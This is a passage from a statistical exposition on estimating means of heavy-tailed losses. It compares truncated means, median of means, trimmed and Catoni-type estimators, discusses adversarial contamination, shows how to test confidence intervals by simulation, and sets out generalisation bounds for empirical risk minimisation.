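- Apply the bound for the plain average to one block of N observations. Its average exceeds μ + η with probability at most 3v/(N^ε·η^(1+ε)), which is 1/4 when η = (12v)^(1/(1+ε))/N^(ε/(1+ε)).
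- The median exceeds μ + η only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most e^(−2k(1/2 − 1/4)²) = e^(−k/8), which is at most δ.

Each block average has only the weak guarantee of a plain average, in which 1/δ appears outside any logarithm. That guarantee is good enough here because each block average needs to be accurate only with probability 3/4. The median of many block averages then has a strong guarantee.

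At ε = 0.5, the constant in front of v^(1/(1+ε))·(L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) is 13.2 for large L, much larger than 2.75, but much of it comes from loose steps in the bound. For n = 10,000, v = 1 and δ = 0.01, there are 37 blocks of 270 observations. The formula gives 1.03, but η itself is 0.81, because the formula allows for rounding in the block size. Replacing the constant 3 for a single block with the √2 derived earlier lowers η to 0.49. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose for so few blocks. If each block fails with probability 1/4, the exact binomial probability that 10 or more of 19 fail is 0.9%, so 19 blocks of 526 are enough. This lowers the width to 0.39, which covers both sides because the √2 bound is two-sided. The two-sided width of the truncated mean is 0.22.

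The number of blocks depends only on δ, so the estimate can be computed without ε or v. They are needed only to calculate the width of the interval. The same estimate therefore satisfies the bound for every valid pair of ε and v, including the pair that gives the narrowest interval. Someone who assumed ε = 0.5 and later learns that the variance is finite can keep the estimate and recompute the width, whereas with truncation they would also have to change the truncation level.

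Adding a constant to every loss shifts the estimate by that constant and doesn't change the width. For the Pareto loss, the two-sided width is 1.15, compared with 0.81 for truncation. If we add 100 to every loss, the width is still 1.15, but the width for truncation around zero rises to about 23.

### Trimmed mean

The trimmed mean drops k observations from each end, and k also depends only on δ. The cut-offs are sample values, so about k/n of the distribution automatically lies beyond each one. For truncation, the user has to compute such a level from u and ε. The trimmed mean's cut-offs also shift with the data, so the relevant moment is the central one.

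*Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) notes that the trimmed mean and the median of means both achieve a width of the optimal order when only a central moment of order between 1 and 2 is finite. For finite variance, van Parys and Zwart quote a width for Lugosi and Mendelson's split-sample variant of the trimmed mean, which comes to 12.7·σ·√(ln(8/δ)/n) with n observations in total. The median of means has width 5.7·σ·√(L/n) under the same assumption.

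These constants come from loose proofs, so they are a poor guide to which estimator has the smaller error in practice. When the variance is finite, an estimator by Lee and Valiant reaches Catoni's constant of √2 without requiring σ, but only up to a factor that tends to 1 as n/L and L both grow. Catoni's bound is explicit for every n above 2L.

The table compares the four estimators. The constant is the factor in front of (L/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) and the moment to the power 1/(1+ε).

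| Estimator | Must be known | Moment | Constant at ε = 0.5 | Constant at ε = 1 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean | ε, u, δ | raw | 2.75 | 2.75 | one pass, one running sum |
| Median of means | δ | central | 13.2, or 6.3 with the √2 bound for each block | 5.7 | one pass, one running sum per block |
| Trimmed mean | δ | central | optimal order | 12.7, with ln(8/δ) for L | one pass, keeping the 2k extreme values |
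| Catoni-type | ε, v, δ | central | 1.09 in the limit | 1.41 in the limit | repeated passes over stored data |

The last column matters mostly when data arrive one at a time. Bubeck and colleagues point out that Catoni's estimator must store the whole sample, while the truncated mean needs constant memory. For a test set of a few million losses, any of the four estimators takes seconds to compute.

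The entries under "must be known" list only what is needed to compute the estimate. To state an interval, a user of any of these estimators needs ε and a bound on the moment, and the impossibility theorem of Bahadur and Savage applies whichever estimator is chosen.

### Centring the truncation on a pilot estimate

Truncation depends on where zero lies. Clipping around a pilot estimate Z of the mean removes this dependence, and Z is computed from separate data. For the Pareto loss with 100 added, the bound of Whitehouse and colleagues gave a width of 5.9 when the pilot was a plain average of 1,000 observations.

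A median of means is a much better pilot. With 23 blocks of 43 observations, it lies within 2.65 of μ with probability at least 0.995. Using this pilot in the bound of Whitehouse and colleagues, with 9,000 observations for the main average and the same total δ of 0.01, cuts the width from 5.9 to 1.27.

The clipping bound from the previous section does better still. If Z is within r of μ, Minkowski's inequality limits the raw moment of X − Z:

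( E|X − Z|^(1+ε) )^(1/(1+ε)) ≤ v^(1/(1+ε)) + r.

Here the right-hand side is 2.92 + 2.65 = 5.57. Clipping at the best level has the constant 1.85, and the remaining failure probability of 0.005 covers both sides, so the width is

1.85 × 5.57 × ( ln 400/9,000 )^(1/3) = 0.90.

The median of means on all 10,000 observations gives 1.15.

Both calculations rely on separate data for the pilot. Given Z, the other 9,000 losses are still independent draws, so Bernstein's inequality applies to their clipped values as if Z were a constant fixed in advance. This argument fails if the same observations are used both to set the level and to compute the average. Suppose a user sets the level from an estimate of u based on the same sample. If the sample happens to contain no large losses, the estimate of u is small, so the level is low and the interval is narrow. The average is also too low, so the interval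 tends to be narrow when the error is large.

A truncation level that depends on the same data can still be valid, but it needs a separate proof. Devroye and colleagues truncate using preliminary estimates of the mean and variance from the same sample, for distributions with bounded kurtosis. The crucial step in their proof shows that the truncated average hardly changes when those estimates change a little. For the trimmed mean, Oliveira and colleagues instead condition on the two cut-offs.

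### When ε or u is unknown

The median of means achieves an error of the best order without knowing the true ε and v. But applications often also need a confidence width, which depends on those values. For example, the bandit algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues chooses the option with the largest sum of estimated mean reward and confidence width, so it can't run without a moment bound, even if it uses the median of means.

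Is this a flaw of the algorithm or of the problem? Lower bounds show that it is the problem. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) treats the two unknowns separately:

- When only u is unknown, there are two bandit problems with the same ε and with moment bounds u and u′ on which any algorithm pays a price that depends on the ratio u′/u. The growth of regret with the number of rounds T stays the same.
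- When only ε is unknown, the growth in T gets worse too. With known ε, the regret can be kept to about T^(1/(1+ε)). An algorithm without that knowledge must exceed this by a factor of order T^(1/16) for some ε. The worst pair in the proof is ε = 1 and ε = 1/3.

The factor T^(1/16) is only about 2.4 at a million rounds, but it grows without limit as T increases.

*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) states the trade-off between any two moment orders. If a strategy uses neither ε nor the moment bound, a good guarantee at the lighter-tailed order limits how good its guarantee can be at the heavier-tailed one. A designer can, for example, accept more regret at ε = 1 to do better at ε = 0.5, but no such strategy can have regret that grows more slowly than T uniformly over all orders. Tuning a strategy for ε = 1 is optimistic, since it then explores too little whenever the true ε is smaller.

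These results are consistent with the adaptive median of means. The estimate adapts, but to decide when an option has had enough trials, the algorithm also needs to know how far off the estimate may be. It cannot determine this from the data alone, because the data cannot rule out a rare, huge reward that has not yet appeared.

*Visible Tails* makes some progress towards computing widths from data. It drops a preset number of the largest observations, computes a moment of user-chosen order from the rest, and uses that moment to build a width. This width reflects the part of the distribution visible in the sample. It can't be guaranteed to hold for every distribution with a finite mean, so a guarantee requires some assumption about the rest of the tail.

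### One estimate for every δ

All four estimators in the table use δ to compute the estimate itself, so a 95% interval and a 99.9% interval are built around different estimates. With finite variance, can intervals around a single estimate have near-Gaussian width, meaning a constant times σ·√((1 + L)/n), over a whole range of δ?

Devroye and colleagues prove that it cannot when the variance is finite but otherwise unknown. Their proof uses Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events and have a variance equal to their mean. For example, suppose the sample contains an average of one event under distribution A and 100 under distribution B, and a single estimate achieves near-Gaussian width with constant √2. Multiplied by n, the estimate should be near 1 under A and near 100 under B.

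1. Under A at δ = e^(−510), the width is √2·√511 = 32. The estimate therefore exceeds 33 with probability at most e^(−510).
2. A sample with at most 130 events is less than e^500 times as likely under B as under A. Under B, such a sample therefore gives an estimate above 33 with probability at most about e^(−10).
3. More than 130 events occur under B in only about 0.2% of samples. So under B the estimate is almost always 33 or less, when it should be near 100.

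The error of 67 is 6.7 standard deviations of the average, but near-Gaussian width at δ = 0.01 allows only 3.3. Requiring accuracy under A at an extremely small δ therefore makes the estimate under B too inaccurate at an ordinary δ. An estimator tuned to δ = 0.01 avoids this problem because its guarantee does not extend to δ = e^(−510). Allowing a constant larger than √2 does not remove the problem, since the same argument then works with a larger ratio between the two variances.

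The obstacle is that the scale σ is unknown. Devroye and colleagues assume that σ lies between two known limits whose ratio is R, and construct a single estimate that works for every δ down to about e^(−n/2), with a constant of 23.8·R. Their method computes a separate confidence interval for each δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Starting from the smallest δ, it adds intervals in order of increasing δ for as long as they all share a point, then returns the midpoint of their overlap. Other assumptions, such as symmetry around the mean or a bound on the kurtosis, can replace the known limits. With bounded kurtosis, the data-driven truncation described above brings the constant close to √2, though over a smaller range of δ.

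For ε below 1, Devroye and colleagues leave open whether a single estimate can achieve the best width at every δ. A practical compromise is the truncated mean with truncation level (un)^(1/(1+ε)), a level that does not depend on δ.

### Contaminated data

So far every observation has been a genuine draw from the distribution of interest. Test sets also contain wrong labels, duplicated records and sometimes deliberate tampering. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, allow an adversary to inspect the sample and then change up to a share α of it. They prove that the median of means still has an error of at most a constant times

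v^(1/(1+ε))·( (ln(2/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) + α^(ε/(1+ε)) ),

and that no estimator has a better order, whether or not the variance is finite. The result covers α up to 0.4.

One altered observation spoils at most one block, so the median stays reliable as long as there are well over 2αn blocks. With n = 10,000 and α = 1%, an adversary can alter 100 observations and spoil all 37 blocks of Lemma 2. One choice that de Juan and Mazuelas allow gives 530 blocks of 18 observations, of which the adversary can spoil at most 100. The user now needs δ and an upper limit on α, and the smaller blocks make the estimate less accurate on clean data.

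Contamination soon becomes the main source of error. In this example with v = 1 and ε = 0.5, the first term in the bracket is 0.08 and the second is 0.22. More data reduce only the first term. Halving the second requires cutting the share of bad observations by a factor of eight.

Truncation also gives some protection, but only if B is lower than usual. At the usual B = 168, changing 100 zeros to 168 raises the truncated mean by 1.68. Lowering B to (u/α)^(1/(1+ε)), or 21.5, limits the increase to 0.22, and the truncation bias is then also at most 0.22.

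When the losses have tails at least as light as a Gaussian's, the median of means is no longer the best choice, because its contamination error is of order α^(2/3), while the trimmed mean's is of order α·√(ln(1/α)). At α = 1%, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.046 and 0.021, respectively.

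## Testing an interval by simulation

To test a claimed interval, one draws many samples of size n from a distribution with a known mean and counts how often the interval contains that mean. This share is the coverage, and it should be at least 1 − δ. If a claim is meant to hold for every distribution with a given moment bound, one distribution on which the interval misses too often refutes it. Good coverage on one distribution is weak evidence of good coverage on others, and many simulations use distributions on which even a faulty interval does well.

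### Intervals with zero width

The earlier spike variable equals 20,000 with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0 otherwise. Its moment of order 1.5 is 1 and its mean is 0.007. With n = 10,000, 99.65% of samples contain only zeros.

The normal-approximation interval at δ = 0.01 is the sample average plus or minus 2.58 sample standard deviations divided by √n. In a sample of zeros, the standard deviation is 0, so the interval is just the point 0 and misses the mean, 0.007. In a sample with one spike, the average is 2 and the interval is 2 ± 5.15, which contains the mean. The interval therefore contains the mean in 0.35% of samples instead of 99%.

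The bootstrap does no better when the sample is all zeros, because it draws new samples from the observed values, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages, which are then all zero. The bootstrap t, a variant, divides each resampled deviation by that resample's own standard deviation. Owen (2025) notes in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* that its intervals can be infinitely long for discrete data. This happens here when the sample has one spike, because 37% of the resamples leave the spike out and have a standard deviation of 0.

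The table gives two-sided intervals at δ = 0.01. The fifth row sets u to the sample average of |X|^1.5.

| Interval | Sample of zeros | Sample with one spike | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −3.15 to 7.15 | 0.35% |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 0 to 0 | 0 to 8 | 0.35% |
| Bootstrap t | 0 to 0 | −1 to infinity | 0.35% |
| Truncated mean, u = 1 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.22 to 0.22 | 100% |
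| Truncated mean, u from the sample | 0 to 0 | −9.6 to 9.6 | 0.35% |
| Median of means, 19 blocks | −0.39 to 0.39 | −0.39 to 0.39 | practically 100% |
| Plain average, constant √2 | −1.26 to 1.26 | 0.74 to 3.26 | 99.65% |

The truncated mean is 0 in every sample because the truncation level is far below 20,000. The last interval misses the true mean in 0.35% of samples, which is within the 1% allowed by δ = 0.01. The same width would be too small for δ = 0.001, which allows misses in only 0.1% of samples.

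Zero-width intervals also occur in practice. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that normal-approximation intervals can have zero width on a 20-question language-model benchmark, where a model can get every question right. For right-or-wrong scores, they recommend intervals designed for proportions, such as Wilson's. Their width stays above zero because they take into account that a score can only be 0 or 1. If we knew that the spike variable could only be 0 or 20,000, a sample of zeros would give an exact 99% upper limit of 0.00046 for the spike's probability, and therefore an upper limit of 9.2 for the mean.

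The normal approximation eventually becomes accurate as the sample grows, but the user may never have a large enough sample. Owen quotes a rule from Boos and Hughes-Oliver that a nominal 95% interval covers the mean at least 94% of the time when n is at least (5.66 × skewness)². By this rule, some online-shopping data need 114,000 observations. The spike variable needs 91 million, enough for a sample to contain about 32 spikes on average. For a Pareto loss with tail index 3 or less, the skewness is infinite or undefined, so the rule gives no finite n.

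### How many repetitions

A small simulation can easily miss a failure rate of 0.35%. An experiment with 100 runs has a 30% chance of containing at least one failure, and raising that chance to 95% takes 848 runs.

An interval can fail in a simulation even if its failure rate is no higher than δ. Suppose someone claims that the plain average of the spike variable lies within 1 of its mean with δ = 0.001, but the true failure rate is 3.5 times that. An interval that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has an 8% chance of producing three or more failures in 1,000 runs, so a test at the 5% level must require at least four. The faulty interval has only a 47% chance of producing that many. With 3,000 runs, the threshold is seven failures, and the faulty interval has a 90% chance of reaching it.

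Confirming δ takes even more work. If R runs contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/R), by the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. This is close to 3/R, which *Missing data as data* calls the rule of three. Verifying δ = 0.001 therefore takes 2,995 runs without a failure. An interval whose true failure rate is 0.0005, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. With a test that allows some failures, it has a 90% chance of passing if there are about 27,000 runs.

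To measure coverage rather than test it against a limit, one can choose the number of runs R from the Monte Carlo standard error, √(c(1 − c)/R), where c is the coverage. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction*, a protocol for a simulation study, plans 1,500 runs because the standard error is then about 0.6 percentage points at 95% coverage. At 99.9% coverage, the same number of runs gives a standard error of 0.08 points, which is nearly as large as the 0.1% failure rate being measured. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that failure rate takes about 100,000 runs.

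*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* advises choosing the number of repetitions based on the desired precision and reporting the Monte Carlo error with the results. *CELEUS* (2026), which constructs intervals for language-model evaluations, is a good example of such reporting. It gives each observed failure rate with a 95% Wilson interval and states that the rates describe coverage only under the stopping rule tested.

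When a simulation runs on several processors, each processor needs its own stream of random numbers. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* warns that arbitrary starting seeds can make the streams overlap, so that supposedly independent samples share values.

### Choosing the test distribution

Suppose a user uses the truncated mean's interval width for the plain average. For n = 10,000 and v = 1, this amounts to claiming that the plain average exceeds the true mean by more than 0.21 with probability at most 0.01. The claim is false, but a typical simulation will not show the error.

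A common test distribution is the Pareto with tail index 3, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Its central moment of order 1.5 is below 1, so the claim applies to it. The standard deviation of the average is 0.0087, and an error of 0.21 is 24 times that. An error this large practically requires a single loss above about 2,100. Van Parys and Zwart approximate the probability that the average exceeds the mean by η as n·P(X > nη), which is about one in a million here. A thousand runs will almost certainly show no failures, and 100,000 runs will probably show none either.

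Another loss is 2,310 with probability 0.000009 and 0 otherwise. Its central moment is also about 1, and one such value is just enough to raise the sample average 0.21 above the mean. At least one occurs in 8.6% of samples, so a thousand runs would produce about 86 failures, compared with the 10 allowed under the claim.

The spike has to be chosen afresh for each n, δ and claimed width w:

- For the plain average, put the nonzero value just above n(w + μ) and give it the largest probability that the moment condition allows. Because μ depends on both, this takes a few rounds of trial and error.
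- For the truncated mean, put the value just above the level B, where truncation removes all of it. If a user assumes u = 0.1 when the true bound is 1, the level at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 is 36 and the stated width is 0.046. A value just above 36 with probability 0.0046 has mean 0.17, and the estimate is always 0. The interval misses in every sample, so one run exposes the error.
- For other estimators, try a few three-point distributions on −a, 0 and a. The hardest distributions that van Parys and Zwart find for the best possible estimator have this form. They need not be the hardest for a particular estimator, but the search is small.

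With so few values, simulation may be unnecessary. The number of spikes in a sample has a binomial distribution, so the coverage is a sum of binomial probabilities. The 8.6% above comes from such a calculation.

An interval can pass these tests and still be wide. A valid interval built from general inequalities often fails far less often than δ allows, so simulations usually show no failures. For example, the truncated mean at δ = 0.01 keeps a spike of 168 that has probability 0.00046, and the estimate exceeds the mean by more than 0.21 only about twice in a million samples.

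Averaging coverage over many distributions can hide one where coverage is poor. Bowyer and colleagues drew a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% normal-approximation intervals covered it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. But for a model with a true accuracy of 99.9%, coverage is at most 10%, because about 90% of 100-question samples contain no wrong answer, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true accuracy.

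An ordinary-sized simulation does reveal poor coverage when the distribution is heavy-tailed enough. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) tested nominal 90% confidence sets for the ratio of two means. In 1,000 repetitions with infinite-variance data, the sets from two standard methods covered the true ratio less than 20% of the time. Coverage also depends on the quantity being estimated. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for the probability of a rare event covered it more than 90% of the time with Gaussian inputs. With inputs from a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has finite variance, coverage fell well short of that for samples smaller than ten million.

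### Published comparisons of estimators

Van Parys and Zwart compare estimators on the Pareto distribution with tail index 3. They lower a clipped mean and several alternatives so that each exceeds the true mean with probability at most roughly e^(−√n/10). Then they record how often each falls more than 0.3 below the true mean. The plain average falls that far below less often than the clipped mean at every sample size they show.

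This win for the plain average is less impressive because nothing is subtracted from the average, so it does not meet the limit on overestimation. Van Parys and Zwart include it only for reference. The clipped mean does badly because its correction, 2·√(11.1/(10√n)), alone exceeds 0.3 until n reaches about 2,400. With the one-sided constant of 1.75 derived earlier, the correction would fall below 0.3 at about 100 observations.

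In a second experiment, they subtract a fixed 0.096 from the plain average. The probability that the result still exceeds the true mean falls only as 1/n². They estimate this probability at about one in 90,000 for n = 10,000, so they would need 265,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Their preferred estimator is the smallest mean among distributions close to the sample in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its probability of exceeding the true mean falls exponentially.

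Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation*, compare the plain average with three Catoni-type estimators. One uses the true variance, one uses the sample variance, and one estimates the mean and variance together. The simulations use samples of 500 observations, 1,000 repetitions, and three skewed distributions with a tail index of 2.1. The table gives the average absolute error.

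| Distribution | Plain average | Best Catoni-type estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Non-central t | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0.172 | 0.154 |
| Burr | 0.081 | 0.073 |

The average error falls by only about 10%. Li and colleagues also plot the error's quantiles from 90% upwards, where the robust estimators are clearly better on all three heavy-tailed distributions. Using the sample variance noticeably worsens Catoni's estimator because the sample variance is unstable. The joint estimator often does best, but in these simulations one of its settings is chosen using the true tail index, which a user would not know.

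These runs provide little information about very small δ. With 1,000 repetitions, the 99% quantile is estimated from the ten largest errors and the 99.9% quantile from about one. For the generalised Pareto distribution, the true root-mean-square error of the plain average is 0.39, more than twice the average error in the table. About 65% of the variance comes from losses so large that only about one would be expected in the experiment's 500,000 draws.

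Oliveira and colleagues compare the plain average, the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator on Student t distributions with 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 degrees of freedom, using samples of 1,000 observations and 100 repetitions. Large observations strongly affect the plain average when the degrees of freedom are low, and the three estimators become similar as the degrees of freedom rise. Catoni's estimator appears slightly better than the trimmed mean. The mean does not exist with 1 degree of freedom, so the errors in that case are only distances from the centre of symmetry.

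Symmetric test distributions also make robust estimators look better than they would on real losses, which are rarely symmetric. Cutting both tails of a symmetric distribution equally causes no bias, but *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) finds that the bias of Catoni-type estimators becomes apparent without symmetry.

None of these three comparisons includes the median of means, which the plain average beats in the following example. Suppose each loss is 54.3 with probability 0.0025 and 0 otherwise, so that the moment of order 1.5 is 1 and the mean is 0.136. A sample of 10,000 contains about 25 nonzero losses, and the plain average typically misses the mean by 0.027. With 37 blocks of 270 losses, slightly more than half of the blocks contain only zeros on average. The median of means is then 0 in about 54% of samples, which is an error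 of 0.136, five times the plain average's typical error. Truncating at level 168 leaves every loss unchanged, so the truncated mean equals the plain average.

### Signs of a faulty interval

Some faults are visible before anyone runs a simulation:

- The width does not change with the assumed u. At ε = 0.5, a tenfold increase in u should make a truncated mean's interval 4.6 times as wide. Losses with a known range are an exception, and so are lower confidence limits for non-negative losses.
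- The user chose the truncation level, or u, after seeing the losses. Such a choice needs its own proof, as the trimmed mean has. A simulation has to repeat the choice in every run, because fixing the level once tests a different procedure.
- The results give only the mean squared error. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) notes that the plain average is already optimal by this measure when the variance is bounded. Gaussian losses and Catoni's spikes with the same variance give it the same mean squared error, but at n = 10,000 the error that it exceeds in about 1% of samples is nearly four times as large for the spikes.
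- The report of a simulation gives coverage without interval lengths. An interval can always reach 100% coverage by being wide enough. In the review in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, 39 of 63 studies of estimators reported coverage, but only 9 of 63 reported the length of the intervals.
- The number of runs is below 3/δ. Even a perfect record then leaves open a failure rate above δ on the very distribution tested.

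## From one predictor to a class of predictors

Every interval so far is for a predictor fixed before looking at the sample. Training instead uses the sample to pick a predictor that does well on it. Suppose 1,000 predictors have independent losses, each distributed like the earlier loss that is 168 with probability 0.00046 and otherwise 0. Each predictor has a risk of 0.077, but its empirical risk is 0 in 1% of samples of 10,000. In a typical sample, about ten of the 1,000 predictors have an empirical risk of 0, and only about four samples in 100,000 have no such predictor. A learner that picks the predictor with the smallest empirical risk therefore almost always picks one with an empirical risk of 0, which is 0.077 below its risk.

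We need a bound that holds for all the predictors at once. From now on we assume that the losses are never negative and that every predictor's loss has a moment of order 1+ε of at most u. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) reports that many older bounds for unbounded losses instead assumed an envelope, a single function with a finite expectation that lies above the loss of every predictor. Our moment assumption applies to each predictor separately.

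### Which side matters

In learning, we want to bound the generalisation gap, the risk minus the empirical risk, because the danger is that the risk is higher than the empirical risk. For non-negative losses, the truncation bound on this gap also holds for the untruncated average, so the gap exceeds 2.75·W with probability at most δ.

A direct proof is shorter and gives a better constant. It appears in Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, who credit the bound to Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*. It starts from the inequality

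e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y^(1+ε)/(1+ε) for y ≥ 0.

Both sides equal 1 at y = 0. The slope of the right side minus that of the left is −1 + y^ε + e^(−y). This is never negative, because y^ε ≥ y and e^(−y) ≥ 1 − y when y is at most 1, and y^ε ≥ 1 when y is larger. Now set y = βX for some β > 0 and take expectations. Chernoff's method gives

P( μ − average ≥ t ) ≤ exp( n·( −βt + β^(1+ε)·u/(1+ε) ) ).

The best β is (t/u)^(1/ε). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

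μ − average ≤ u^(1/(1+ε))·( (1+ε)L/(εn) )^(ε/(1+ε)).

This is W times a constant that is 1.44 at ε = 0.5, 1.41 at ε = 1, and never above 1.45. For u = 1, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.11, compared with 0.21 from truncation. The loss of 168 in the opening example shows that the constant can't be much below 1.

The sharper constant changes an earlier comparison. In this example, the upper bound on the risk is either the plain average plus 0.111 or the truncated mean plus 0.186. The truncated mean gives the smaller bound only if the losses above the truncation level add up to more than about 750.

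The power of 1/δ in the bounds for the plain average comes entirely from the other side, where a single huge loss can push the average up. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) also states the two sides separately. It attributes the one-sided version to Vapnik but adds that his proofs do not seem correct or complete.

If the losses have a known lower limit a, which need not be zero, we can apply the bound to X − a. But some losses have no lower limit. For example, the negative logarithm of a probability density can be so negative where the density is high that a single value brings the average far below the risk.

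### A thousand predictors at once

For N predictors, the union bound gives each one a failure probability of δ/N, so ln(N/δ) replaces L. The table uses u = v = 1, n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| Number of predictors | Risk minus empirical risk, direct proof | Risk minus empirical risk, from truncation | Empirical risk minus risk, Lemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 208 |
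| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 20,800 |

The gap bound grows by about a third when N goes from 1 to 1,000. It covers every predictor in the class, so it holds for whatever rule the learner uses to pick one. According to Eshima and colleagues, Aminian's uniform bound for finite classes comes from the same union bound. Aminian's bound has rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)) in n, the same as for a single predictor.

The 208 in the last column is large partly because the empirical risk can be far from the true risk. For example, suppose each of 1,000 predictors has an independent loss that is 1,000,000 with probability one in a billion and otherwise 0. The moment of order 1.5 is 1 and the risk is 0.001. In 1% of samples, at least one of the predictors has a loss of 1,000,000, which makes its empirical risk 100.

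That predictor has a very high empirical risk, so a learner that minimises empirical risk won't choose it. But someone who wants to publish a two-sided interval for each of the 1,000 predictors has to accept the figure in the last column or use a different estimate of the risk.

### The excess risk in three parts

A small gap means that the learned predictor performs about as well as it seemed to. It doesn't mean that the predictor was a good choice. For that we need the excess risk. Write ĥ for the predictor with the smallest empirical risk and h* for the one with the smallest risk. Then

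risk(ĥ) − risk(h*) = [ risk(ĥ) − empirical(ĥ) ] + [ empirical(ĥ) − empirical(h*) ] + [ empirical(h*) − risk(h*) ].

Take the brackets from left to right, with δ/2 for each one that needs a probability bound:

- ĥ depends on the sample, so its gap needs the bound for all N predictors. This is the cheap side. With N = 1,000, the bound is 0.15.
- The middle bracket is never positive, because ĥ minimises the empirical risk.
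- The last bracket is on the costly side. But h* is a single predictor, and it does not depend on the sample even though nobody knows which one it is. No union bound is necessary. Lemma 3 at δ/2 gives 3.3.

So N enters only through ln N, and the total is still about 3.5 because of one predictor. Many papers instead bound the excess risk by twice the largest deviation in either direction over the whole class. For the plain average, that would also put N inside the large term.

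A more careful calculation replaces the constant 3 in Lemma 3 with √2 and assigns 99% of δ to the last bracket, which lowers the total to 1.44. This is still uninformative, because u = 1 already implies that every risk is at most 1. With a million examples, the total is 0.31, of which 0.27 comes from h*.

The large term in the three-part split reflects a real failure of empirical risk minimisation, which can occur with only two predictors. Suppose one has a loss of 10,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, so its risk is 0.01, and the other always has a loss of 0.99. In a sample of 10,000, a single large loss raises the first predictor's empirical risk to 1.00, so the learner picks the second. This happens in about 1% of samples and gives an excess risk of 0.98, even though the gap bound holds throughout.

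### Minimising the truncated risk

The cure is to choose the predictor by its truncated empirical risk, with one level B for the whole class. The same three brackets apply, with truncated averages in place of plain ones. The middle bracket is again at most zero. For every predictor in the class,

risk − truncated average ≤ u/B^ε + √( 2u·B^(1−ε)·ln(2N/δ)/n ),

and for h* alone,

truncated average − risk ≤ √( 2u·B^(1−ε)·ln(2/δ)/n ) + B·ln(2/δ)/(3n).

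The bias appears only in the upper line and the range term only in the lower one, for the reasons given earlier for non-negative losses. With B = (un/ln(2N/δ))^(1/(1+ε)) = 88, the two lines come to 0.26 and 0.11, so the excess risk is at most their sum, 0.37. With a million examples and B tuned to that sample size, it is at most 0.08. In the two-predictor example, truncation removes the loss of 10,000, so the learner always picks the good predictor.

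Replacing large losses with zero favors predictors whose mistakes are all very large. Suppose the truncation threshold is 88 and a predictor's loss is just above 88 with probability 0.0012 and otherwise 0. Its risk is 0.107, but its truncated empirical risk is 0 in every sample, so the learner selects it over a predictor whose loss is always 0.01. Clipping instead counts each of those mistakes as 88. It also lowers the guarantee, to 0.26 with a clipping level of 20.

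A learner can choose a predictor by its clipped risk and then report the plain average of that predictor's losses plus 0.15, instead of the truncated average. The uniform gap bound covers whichever predictor the learner chooses from the class.

The tilted empirical risk, −(1/β)·ln( average of e^(−βX) ) with β > 0, is a smooth alternative to clipping. A larger β reduces the influence of large losses. For the ten losses with 40.1 in last place and β = 1, the tilted empirical risk is 0.51, compared with 0.49 from clipping at 1. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian and colleagues (2025) obtain the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)) for this estimator under a bounded moment of order 1+ε.

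Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky, in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, object to this whole approach. The minimiser of an average of truncated losses, they point out, is not necessarily the minimiser of the risk. They prefer to compute a robust estimate of each predictor's risk, using a Catoni-type estimator, and to minimise that. For a finite class, their excess risk is at most

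8·( 2^ε·C·u )^(1/(1+ε))·( ln(2N/δ)/n )^(ε/(1+ε)),

where C is the constant in the estimator's influence function, 0.44 at ε = 0.5. In the running example this is 0.62, so their guarantee is weaker than the 0.37 for plain truncation. That is mostly a matter of loose constants, and in their experiments the Catoni-type method did beat the alternatives. The objection also has less force than it seems. Truncation does change which predictor wins, but the bias term already limits the damage. Computation favours truncation too. A Catoni-type estimate solves an equation for each predictor, which Fang and colleagues admit can be prohibitive when the class is large.

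### Infinite classes and covering numbers

For a class such as all linear predictors, N is infinite and the union bound fails. The traditional solution is to replace the class with finitely many representatives. The covering number at radius r is the smallest number of functions such that every predictor's loss is within distance r of at least one of them, under a chosen metric.

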